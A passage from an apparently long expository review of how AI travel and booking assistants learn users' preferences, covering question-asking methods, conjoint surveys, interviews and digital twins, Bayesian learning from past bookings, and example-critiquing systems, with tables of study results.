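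None of the three topics in the experiment involved spending money. Someone who reads one article can still read another, while someone who pays for flight B gives up $650. The experiment therefore doesn't show that five minutes of conversation would reveal how much a traveller would pay to avoid a stop.

### Keeping track of the weights

GPT-4 kept no explicit record in GATE of how much each feature mattered to the user. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one. Their system, OPEN, leaves the wording to a language model and the arithmetic to a probability model. It works as follows:

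1. The language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The probability model creates many imaginary users, each with a different set of weights on the ten features. The weights vary more for features that the language model ranked higher.
3. The system considers every possible comparison between two options with two features each, and picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most.
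4. The language model turns that comparison into an ordinary question, with a sample article for each option.
5. After the user answers, the probability model gives more influence to the imaginary users who would probably have answered the same way, and creates new ones that resemble them.

An option's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the chance that a user prefers option *a* to option *b* is

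*P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))*

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by 2 points, its chance is 88%. The formula allows for people sometimes choosing against their usual taste, so one odd answer doesn't rule anything out.

The question that reduces uncertainty most may not be the most valuable one. The $270 and $650 questions each separate one traveller from the other two, so each reduces uncertainty by 0.92 bits, but the $650 question is worth $27 more. OPEN's approach makes more sense when an assistant is learning about someone for later use and doesn't yet know what the options will be. If the flights are already on the screen, the assistant should ask the question most likely to improve the booking.

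Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per condition. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose between headlines in 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. On a measure that gives more weight to early gains in accuracy, OPEN beat both a language model working alone and a version that showed users the bare feature codes. Accuracy rose less when a language model replaced either part of OPEN, whether by picking the comparisons or by making the predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions.

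However, a language model made far better predictions from answers to open questions than from answers to comparisons. OPEN could not use answers to open questions because its probability model cannot read free-form text.

The researchers also asked participants to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices poorly, and the weights OPEN had learned predicted them better. In the flight example, the $80 and $150 travellers could both rank journey time first and stops last, yet C suits one and B suits the other. A sign-up form that asks people to rank price, time and stops would not reveal this difference.

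### Conjoint surveys

Market researchers have long estimated such weights with *conjoint surveys*. People choose between made-up products whose attributes the researcher has deliberately varied, and the researcher works out from their choices how much each attribute matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on an hour of their time.

The traveller who values time at $80 an hour and avoiding a stop at $50 might answer four such questions as follows. The alternative in each is a $300 flight that takes 8 hours and makes one stop.

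| Flight offered instead | Choice | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| $440, 6 hours, one stop | Takes it | An hour is worth at least $70 |
| $480, 6 hours, one stop | Keeps the $300 flight | An hour is worth at most $90 |
| $340, 8 hours, non-stop | Takes it | Avoiding a stop is worth at least $40 |
| $360, 8 hours, non-stop | Keeps the $300 flight | Avoiding a stop is worth at most $60 |

The traveller's choice of C over A and B fitted several very different pairs of rates, but these four answers leave only a narrow range because the researcher controls the options and can change the hours while keeping the stops fixed. On real routes, the two usually change together.

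Actual surveys vary several attributes at once and allow for inconsistent answers. The researcher fits weights with a formula like the one in OPEN. Suppose the fitted weights for this traveller are −0.02 per dollar, −1.6 per hour and −1 per stop. Dividing the other weights by the weight on a dollar converts them to money, giving $80 an hour (1.6 / 0.02) and $50 a stop (1 / 0.02). The same weights predict that the traveller would choose C over A only about 61% of the time, because the two flights differ by just $23 in total cost.

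A long series of choices is tiring. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) notes that adaptive conjoint surveys shorten the task by adjusting later questions to earlier answers. It also proposes having language models imitate individual customers and take the survey for them. This would save customers time, but the results would depend on how good the imitation is.

Survey respondents also don't have to pay for what they choose, so someone may tick the $440 flight and then balk at the payment page. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared survey answers about immigrants with a benchmark of what people had really done. The best design showed two immigrant profiles side by side, and its estimates of how much each attribute mattered were within 2 percentage points of the benchmark on average. Survey answers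 have matched real behaviour less well in other subjects, and poorly in hiring. The 2-point figure also describes averages over many respondents, so a survey could correctly estimate the average value travellers place on an hour and still misjudge most of the individuals whose flights an assistant has to book.

### Two-hour interviews

Surveys can cover only what their designers thought to include. An interview lets people bring up whatever they consider important, and the interviewer can follow up. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of how well interviews predict individual answers. The researchers have since rerun the test with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

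An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a standard script, which began with the person's life story and moved on to topics such as encounters with the police, and it made up its own follow-up questions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances) and a personality test, and played games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later.

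For each person, the researchers put one kind of background information into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. They withheld the answer to each target question and dropped questions that overlapped too much with the interview. The table shows how often the model picked the person's actual answer across 150 survey questions.

| Source of the answers | Correct |
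|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with a short self-description written by the person | 59.7% |
| Model with demographics (such as age, gender, race and politics) | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both interview and survey | **72.8%** |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview and the survey were equally useful, and combining them helped because interviews did better on work, background and religion, while surveys did better on attitudes. The self-descriptions added almost nothing, which fits what Li and colleagues found about people describing their own preferences.

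An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers, not that they gave the right answer 85% of the time. In the newer results, the interview agents reach 87% on that scale. But giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75%, so the scale makes a small amount of personal knowledge look like a lot. It is more informative to compare how much of the gap between demographics and the person's own consistency each method closed. The interview closed about 47% of it, and the interview and survey together closed 65%.

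In the games, by contrast, the two-hour interview did not improve predictions of what participants would do with real money. They decided, for instance, how much of a sum to share with another player or whether to trust someone with money. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the largest possible miss, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played a second time, their choices differed from their first round by 0.21.

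The games, like flight bookings, involve real money, so this result deserves more weight than the survey scores. But the games measure generosity and trust, and the interviewer never asked how people shop or travel. An interview about trips might predict bookings much better than a life-story interview predicts generosity.

### Tests of digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers on behalf of a particular person, using what that person has said before. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building them, with answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. In its first test, twins matched people's answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The test didn't compare the twins with models given only demographic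 information.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects including luxury shopping, online privacy and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart, across 164 outcomes.

The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same.

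| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | **0.748** | **0.20** |

The 500 answers took people almost two and a half hours to give, but made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did (the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance). The answers did improve the correlation, though it remained weak. Suppose two people rate something 2 and 4, and a model with only demographics predicts 3 for both. Twins that predict 3 and 5 get the order right but are also off by one point each. In travel, such twins would be somewhat better at predicting which of two people minds layovers more, but hardly better at predicting how much each person minds them.

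The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the demographics-only model's answers than to their human counterparts'. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and they tended to be better informed and more rational than the people they stood for. In one study they did not reproduce the *compromise effect*, people's tendency to favour a middle option, which might lead a real traveller to choose flight C.

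These results come from GPT-4.1, an older model, but correlations were also low when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation with any setup was 0.23.

Park and colleagues got better results when they repeated part of this analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. With demographics alone, their simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues would expect. When they added the interview and survey, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. Rich information can therefore help a model simulate the person rather than a stereotype, at least on some questions.

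The most likely explanation for the difference is how closely the background information relates to what the model has to predict. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes and from an interview about the same areas of life. They estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' new studies covered subjects that the original 500 questions had barely touched. The results from the games also fit this explanation, because it is hard to predict how someone will share money with strangers from a life story or an attitude survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower, which also suggests that general knowledge about people doesn't apply well to particular ones.

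If this explanation is right, a travel assistant would learn more from three questions about flights than from 300 about personality.

### Interviewers that adapt

A fixed script can't know in advance which questions will matter for a given person. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, describe an AI interviewer that weighs the benefit of continuing against the length of the interview. It scores an interview as

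*utility = α × planned topics covered + γ × new topics discovered − β × length*

where the researcher sets α, β and γ according to what the interview is for. One part of the system talks to the interviewee, and another keeps notes on which topics still need attention. Every couple of turns, a third part simulates several ways the conversation could continue and recommends the one with the highest expected utility. When nothing useful remains on the list, the interview ends.

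Anugraha and colleagues first tried SparkMe on 200 simulated workers talking about their use of AI. SparkMe covered 98% of the planned topics within 38 turns, while the best of four other systems reached 93%. Then 70 real workers each did an interview of up to 45 minutes, half with SparkMe and half with MimiTalk, another AI interviewer. On five-point scales, the workers rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). They found the two equally comfortable to talk to. The researchers didn't compare SparkMe with human interviewers.

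SparkMe's score rewards new information even when it would not change a decision. For example, a traveller's fear of flying might count as a new topic but make no difference to the choice between A, B and C. A booking assistant could keep the simulated conversations but replace the topic count with the expected improvement in the booking, as in Dong and colleagues' rule. Neither study tried that combination.

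### Turning answers into a profile

An assistant can store what it learns as text or as numbers. The simplest method is to keep the original words and insert them into the prompt each time, as Park and colleagues did with interview transcripts averaging about 6,500 words. An assistant can use survey answers the same way. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) describes agents built from each person's full list of questions and answers, about 175 items, without an interview.

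Shorter profiles work almost as well. When Park and colleagues had a language model condense each interview into bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead deleted a random 80% of the transcript, it fell to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, because random pieces of a long conversation touch on more subjects than its first 24 minutes. Peng and colleagues cut their profiles to a tenth of the length by replacing raw answers with statements such as a personality score and how it compared with other people's, and the twins performed about the same.

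Methods such as OPEN and conjoint surveys produce numerical profiles. A profile might show that a traveller would pay $80 to save an hour and $50 to avoid a stop. The assistant can then rank any list of flights by adding the dollar value of each flight's hours and stops to its fare. The user can also read and correct the profile, which recovers some of the literal view's advantage of being easy to check.

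Storing preferences only as text or only as numbers loses information. Suppose a traveller tells the interviewer, "I missed a family dinner because of a tight connection, so I avoid them now unless I'd save real money." A summary might read "avoids tight connections, flexible for large savings". That records a preference about connection times that the total-cost formula leaves out, but it doesn't specify whether $270 counts as real money. The assistant could store the sentence, ask about the amount and save the answer as a number. It should keep fixed conditions, such as a visa restriction, in a separate list so that no saving can override them.

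Profiles also go out of date. When Park and colleagues' participants repeated a survey after two weeks, they answered about a fifth of the questions differently, partly because they had changed their minds and partly because some answers were careless or uncertain. An assistant that treats a year-old answer as settled may be acting on one the traveller would no longer give.

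## The view that the assistant should learn from past choices

An assistant can learn many of a traveller's preferences from past flight bookings, without taking up the traveller's time with questions. The traveller made those choices while comparing real flights at real prices. Supporters of this view add that bookings can reveal preferences the traveller never put into words. For example, someone who pays $120 more to arrive two hours sooner has shown that an hour was worth at least $60 to them on that trip.

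Travellers with many different preferences can make the same choice, so the assistant has to combine evidence from several choices and act sensibly before it is certain what the user wants. The standard way to do this is *Bayesian updating*.

### What one choice reveals

The assistant starts with a probability for each type of traveller and revises it after each choice:

*P(type | choice) ∝ P(choice | type) × P(type)*

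A type becomes more probable if it was likely to make the choice that the assistant saw, and less probable if it was not.

Suppose the three travellers in the running example are equally likely at first, and that on an earlier trip this person took flight C when only A and C were on sale. The $20 traveller would have been $189 better off with A. If people always pick their best flight, this person can't be the $20 traveller, and the other two remain equally likely. The $20 traveller is unlikely but still possible if people sometimes make mistakes. The last column below allows for mistakes with the choice formula from OPEN, counting $100 as one point of score. The lower rows give the average total cost of each flight, with the lowest in bold.

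| | Before the choice | After, if people never slip | After, if they sometimes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 traveller | 33% | 0% | 8% |
| $80 traveller | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| $150 traveller | 33% | 50% | 58% |
| Cost of A | $1,068 | $1,429 | $1,439 |
| Cost of B | $1,117 | **$1,256** | **$1,259** |
| Cost of C | **$1,028** | $1,275 | $1,282 |

The assistant saw the traveller choose C when the only alternative was A, and it now recommends B. That choice showed that the traveller would pay to save time, and B saves more time.

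B leads by only about $20, and one more choice could show which traveller is booking. Suppose the traveller next chooses between two one-stop flights, an 8-hour one for $300 and a 6-hour one for $500. The $80 traveller would take the slower flight and the $150 traveller the faster one. Knowing which of them is booking would lower the average cost by another $52.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the person who took C now asks for "the cheapest flight". Under the earlier assumptions about how people word requests, the $150 traveller would hardly ever say that. Neither this wording nor the earlier choice would identify the traveller alone, but together they should make the assistant about 98% sure that this is the $80 traveller, so it should book C.

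### Requests as evidence of choices

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this combination of words and choices in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, using a flight-booking game called FLIGHTPREF. They paired players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One player was the traveller, with randomly assigned preferences over eight features such as airline and price, and the other was the assistant. Both saw three flights, and the traveller typed a request for the best one.

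The flights changed in later rounds, but the traveller's preferences stayed the same. The assistant could guess which flight the traveller wanted or ask for another request. Correct guesses earned points and wrong ones lost points for both players, so travellers had a reason to write requests that would also help in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 requests, ranging from "i like the flight that is $64" to "anything but american".

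Such a request can point to one flight, describe the traveller's general preferences, or do some of both. Lin and colleagues built this into a formula:

*P(words | preferences) = α × P(words, if chosen to point to the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words, if chosen to describe the preferences)*

They set α at 0.5 and used Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the words. In their example, a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The flight alone would suggest that the traveller might like JetBlue, high fares or both. The wording suggests that the traveller chose it for the airline and may still prefer a low fare when the airlines are the same.

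The researchers then tested how well the estimated preferences predicted the best of three new flights. The program was right 59.1% of the time using both the words and the choice they implied, 57.8% using the words alone, and 52.8% using the implied choice alone. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. A program that knew three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the other five, would have scored 60.2%.

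The score for choices is low partly because the program was not given the choices directly. It had to infer from the wording which flight the traveller meant, and the component that did this was right only about 74% of the time. A booking site that records what people buy would avoid those errors.

Choices also became more useful as the games went on. Travellers kept mentioning their strongest preferences, so later requests often repeated earlier ones, but each new choice gave information about all eight features. In one round, the flight a traveller wanted suggested that they liked arriving late, which they hadn't mentioned in their request.

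The players were real people who were given preferences to act on instead of using their own. Lin and colleagues also ran the test on the 91 games in which the pairs had scored highest, so ordinary requests would probably give an assistant less information about what the user prefers.

### Five rounds with a simulated traveller

Qiu and colleagues based their flight task on this game but removed the typed requests, cut the eight features to four and used simulated users. These changes let them calculate how well an ideal assistant would do. In each of five rounds, an assistant saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights.

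The ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, updates those probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
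| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People acting as the assistant | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | **58** | **81** |

Most of the language models, which date from 2024 and 2025, learned little after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, but after five rounds it had only matched the ideal assistant's score after one. More data didn't help the smaller Gemma model, which still scored 37% after 30 rounds, and neither did an instruction to reason step by step.

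Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant with someone's whole booking history might therefore treat them much as an assistant that takes requests literally would.

The models also failed to use some of what they had inferred. Qiu and colleagues asked them to estimate how much the user cared about each feature, then calculated the best flight from those estimates. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 42% to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%. When the researchers instead gave the smaller Gemma model the ideal assistant's own estimates, its direct recommendations hardly improved. These results support having a separate program do the arithmetic, as OPEN does.

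### Why good guesses taught more than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then *fine-tuned* three of the smaller models, or trained them further on examples. They used 6,240 five-round conversations in two versions. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user chose. In the other, it recommended whatever the ideal assistant would have guessed at that point, even when that guess was wrong. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and shopping. The table gives the percentage correct after five rounds.

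| Task | Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | **76** |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | **75** |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | **68** |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | **66** |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | **65** |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | **59** |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | **73** |
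| | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | **70** |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | **69** |

Training on the ideal assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. In the earlier example, if people never choose by mistake, half of the travellers who took C over A will take B when all three flights are on sale, and half will take C. A model trained on correct answers is therefore given different answers after identical histories, and no single example shows which part of the answer was predictable. The ideal assistant recommends B every time, because B is the best bet on that evidence, so each of its guesses shows the model what to conclude from the history.

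The researchers tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers are useful in themselves, but replacing 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones cut the final score to 45%. The second was that the ideal assistant's guesses helped because its starting assumption, that all users are equally likely, was true of the simulated users. When the researchers gave it false assumptions opposite to Gemma's own, a model trained on its guesses still scored 66%, against 61% for training on correct answers.

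The shopping result matters most for real assistants. The shopping task used real products with long descriptions, and users with goals such as a machine-washable shirt, so the researchers could not calculate an ideal assistant for it. Training on simple made-up flights still improved the models' performance on shopping. Models trained directly on shopping did even better, at 81% to 84%.

In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside these fine-tuned models, focusing on Gemma, to see where the advantage came from (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*). The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

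Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple statistical tools called *probes* to read each model's estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity, then calculated which flight those estimates favoured. For the model trained on guesses, choosing flights this way raised agreement with the ideal assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using nearly everything the probes could find. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%. That model had learned things about the user that it was not using, though its estimates were also worse than the other model's.

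The researchers also altered the estimates directly by overwriting part of a model's internal activity with the pattern for a different kind of user, such as one who prefers low fares. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should, and only then. The model trained on guesses scored 77% on this test, while the other scored 52%, close to chance. Training on guesses thus improved both the model's estimates of what users want and how well it used them.

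### Real choices and newer models

The simulated users in these tests always chose according to their preferences, and accuracy was lower when Qiu and colleagues used choices made by 500 real people. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses real people's choices from seven datasets, including a survey of Swiss rail and car travellers and a record of actual trips in London.

Arcanjo and colleagues use a language model to estimate what a person would pay for each attribute, such as saving an hour of travel, before the system has data on any choices. A separate program starts from these estimates and updates them as choices arrive. They compared this method with putting the same past choices in the language model's prompt and having it predict the next one. The separate program was up to 18 percentage points more accurate and never significantly worse.

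The language model, Qwen3-32B, is small by current standards, and the ranges it gave for its estimates were far too narrow. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the program could learn from new choices at a normal speed. *BayesBench* (2026) found a related problem in a test of seven models with downloadable weights. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a series of clues, but in a coin task they could become more certain than the evidence justified.

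For the newest models, the best evidence comes from *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 42 people logged what they ate, bought, watched and did for 28 to 44 days. The study tested 54 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on predicting the participants' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full log, the average rose to 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. Adding a profile, which included the person's self-description, gained only another 3.5 points. This may understate the profile's value, because the researchers always added it after the log, which could already have revealed some of the same information.

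The scores with the log may also be too high. A language model wrote about half of the logged events, partly to express preferences from the participants' survey answers. Without those events, accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points in the four models the researchers checked. But Park and colleagues found that people's own answers change from week to week, so a perfect score was probably out of reach.

*JARVIS-Bench* shows that even the strongest models are wrong about many of a person's preferences after seeing a month of that person's behaviour. It can't show whether current models still stop learning after one choice, because it doesn't repeat the flight task and its logs contain what people did without the options they turned down.

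### What the booking record leaves out

In the running example, the assistant knew that B was not on sale when the traveller took C, but a booking history may contain only the purchase. If the assistant wrongly assumed that B had been available, it would conclude that this was the $80 traveller and keep booking C. That would cost the $150 traveller $143 on every such trip.

An assistant can avoid this error by storing the options along with the choice, but it often picks those options itself. If it shows only cheap two-stop flights, even the $150 traveller will build up a history of booking them. An assistant that ignored its own role in selecting the options would infer that the traveller prefers cheap, slow flights and offer more of them.

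Some menus reveal much more about a user's preferences than others, just as some questions in a conjoint survey do. When Qiu and colleagues picked the most informative menus they could find, the ideal assistant became almost perfect after five rounds. An ordinary booking history may contain few menus that informative.

The same person can also have different budgets on different trips. *Beyond Movie Recommendations* (2016), a study of the travel site Booking.com, describes a user who made a holiday booking and a business booking with little activity in between. Suppose such a person behaves like the $20 traveller on holiday and the $150 traveller at work. An assistant that averaged the two would book C every time, wasting $189 on each holiday and $143 on each business trip. Keeping two profiles would work better, but each would be based on fewer choices.

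Users' mistaken choices do more damage when the assistant assumes that users never make mistakes. The ideal assistant in Qiu and colleagues' study rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with even one choice, so a single wrong choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. When the researchers made simulated users choose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on the ideal assistant's guesses did better than the ideal assistant. Allowing for mistakes, as in the last column of the first table, also protects against this problem, but the assistant then needs more choices to become confident.

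Most travellers don't supply many past choices. *Beyond Movie Recommendations* notes that many Booking.com users take only one or two holidays a year. At two bookings a year, the five rounds in Qiu and colleagues' test would take two and a half years. Recommendation researchers call the lack of data on a new user the *cold start* problem. *The Continuous Cold Start Problem in e-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Kamps and colleagues, 2015) argues that this problem keeps coming back on sites like Booking.com, because even known users visit rarely and their interests change.

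Someone who once booked youth hostels may now want a family resort. Some learning methods don't address this problem. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), whose method turns a user's feedback into written rules, explicitly assumes that preferences stay stable while the assistant is in use. An assistant could give old bookings less weight, but for someone who travels once a year that would leave almost nothing to learn from.

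A traveller's past choices may include nothing relevant to a new kind of trip. In *JARVIS-Bench*, removing entertainment from the logs lowered the scores of three versions of GPT-5 by 11 to 14 points on questions about leisure, even though the logs still covered the rest of each person's daily life. Similarly, years of solo business flights may reveal little about how much a traveller will mind changing planes with a baby.

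## The view that people find out what they want by seeing options

A parent who has never flown with a baby may not be able to say how much changing planes will bother them, but may reject a five-hour layover ending at midnight as soon as they see it. On this view, people notice or form many of their preferences only when they see actual options, so no question asked beforehand can reveal them. The assistant should show a few flights early and learn from the user's reaction.

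This view has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the preference already exists and an option brings it to mind, as with the traveller in *ACCORD* who remembers their luggage when the assistant mentions a checked bag. In the stronger version, the person has no preference until they compare the options, and different options might have produced a different preference. If the stronger version is right, an assistant that shows options to learn a user's preference also helps to create it.

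### Preferences made on the spot

The stronger version of this view comes from psychology. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews two decades of experiments in which people's preferences changed depending on how they were asked. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets with 25-cent chips. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

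When the gamblers had to choose between the safer bet and the long shot, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

Slovic argues that reversals happen because a price is an amount of money, so people who have to name one pay more attention to the amounts they could win. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. Reversals also occur without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, people took the earlier payment 74% of the time, but they priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

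A traveller might put one dollar value on avoiding a stop when asked directly, and imply another when choosing between two flights. Slovic doesn't treat the choice as the true preference. In a problem about two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. When choosing, people tend to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute, partly because that is easy to justify. These experiments are a reason to doubt any single method of learning preferences, including watching how people react to flights on a screen.

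Slovic also draws on the work of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker". In their account, people build their preferences rather than read them off a master list, and the shortcuts they use depend on how complex the choice is and how much time they have. A traveller with three flights to compare might weigh dollars against hours. With sixty, the same traveller might discard everything with two stops and take the cheapest of the rest. In the running example, that shortcut leads to flight C, even for the $20 traveller, who would be $189 better off with A.

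Slovic applies this account to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Several economists tried to eliminate preference reversals and mostly failed, but two teams succeeded in experimental markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A consultant who flies the same route every week also gets repetition and feedback, so their preferences are probably firmer than those of a family booking its first long-haul trip.

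### Means and fundamental objectives

Questions can also mislead people who know exactly what they want. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguished a *fundamental objective*, what a person ultimately cares about, from a *means objective*, which they pursue because they expect it to help them achieve the fundamental one. Pu, Faltings and Torrens give an example in *Effective Interaction Principles for Online Product Search Environments* of someone who needs room for three children and their luggage. If a website first asks whether they want a car or a van, they will probably say a van, and miss station wagons that would have worked just as well.

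In one travel example, someone wants to arrive at 15:00 but has to enter a departure time. The traveller guesses that the trip takes five hours and enters 10:00. The site finds a five-hour journey with a change of planes, and the traveller never sees a direct flight that leaves at 13:00 and takes two hours. A site that asks about airlines before prices causes a similar problem, because someone who wants a low fare may name the airline they believe is cheapest.

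Requests can also contain means objectives. A traveller who wants a short journey might ask for a non-stop flight and get one that takes 12 hours, when a flight with one stop would have taken eight.

The site could solve the 15:00 problem by asking when the traveller needs to arrive, so the example is a stronger argument against fixed forms than against asking in general. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation*, by Pu, Faltings and Torrens, reports a survey of ten commercial flight-booking sites, almost all of which imposed a fixed order of decisions. A language model can instead ask why someone wants a van.

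Other preferences are harder to learn by asking. Pu and colleagues note that travellers don't think to mention where they would hate to change planes until they see an itinerary with a connection there. Showing an itinerary and seeing whether the traveller objects is quicker than asking about every possible airport.

### Travel systems that began with examples

In 1997, Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh described the Automated Travel Assistant (ATA), which started showing flights once a traveller had given just a few preferences. Faltings, Pu and colleagues explain in *Designing Example-critiquing Interaction* that it displayed five flights at a time. Three were the best matches for the preferences given so far, and the other two were the cheapest flight and the one with the shortest flying time. The traveller responded by changing or adding preferences, and ATA searched again. It ran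 online for several months.

Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, developed this approach in SmartClient and its successor Isy-travel, which became a commercial tool for business travel. They called the method *example critiquing*. For a trip from Geneva to Hamburg, it works like this:

1. The traveller enters the cities and dates.
2. The system assumes some common preferences, such as a low price and few connections, and finds the 30 itineraries that fit them best.
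3. The traveller objects to something in an itinerary. For example, it has a return flight at 17:30, and their meeting will probably run later than that.
4. The system adds the objection to its list of preferences and ranks the itineraries again. The traveller can give any preference more weight, or delete it.
5. The traveller keeps objecting until one of the itineraries is good enough to book.

The system treats each objection as a penalty, not a hard condition. If the traveller wants to arrive by 18:00, an earlier arrival has no penalty, and a later one has a penalty that grows with the delay. The system adds up the weighted penalties and lists the itineraries with the lowest totals first. This resembles the total-cost formula for flights A, B and C, except that the traveller adds each term when an example makes it relevant. If no itinerary satisfies every preference, the system shows the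 closest ones and marks the violations in red.

Faltings, Pu and Zhang state in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints* that Isy-travel users found itineraries much closer to their wishes, with less effort, than people using traditional tools such as Travelocity. They give no numbers, so the group's work on student housing is better evidence.

### Choosing what to show

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes a student who asks for the lowest rent but doesn't mention that she would also like an unfurnished place less than 10 minutes from the university. Given how she weighs these preferences, option 4 in the paper's example is the best for her.

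| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Score as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | – |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.451 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | **0.494** |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
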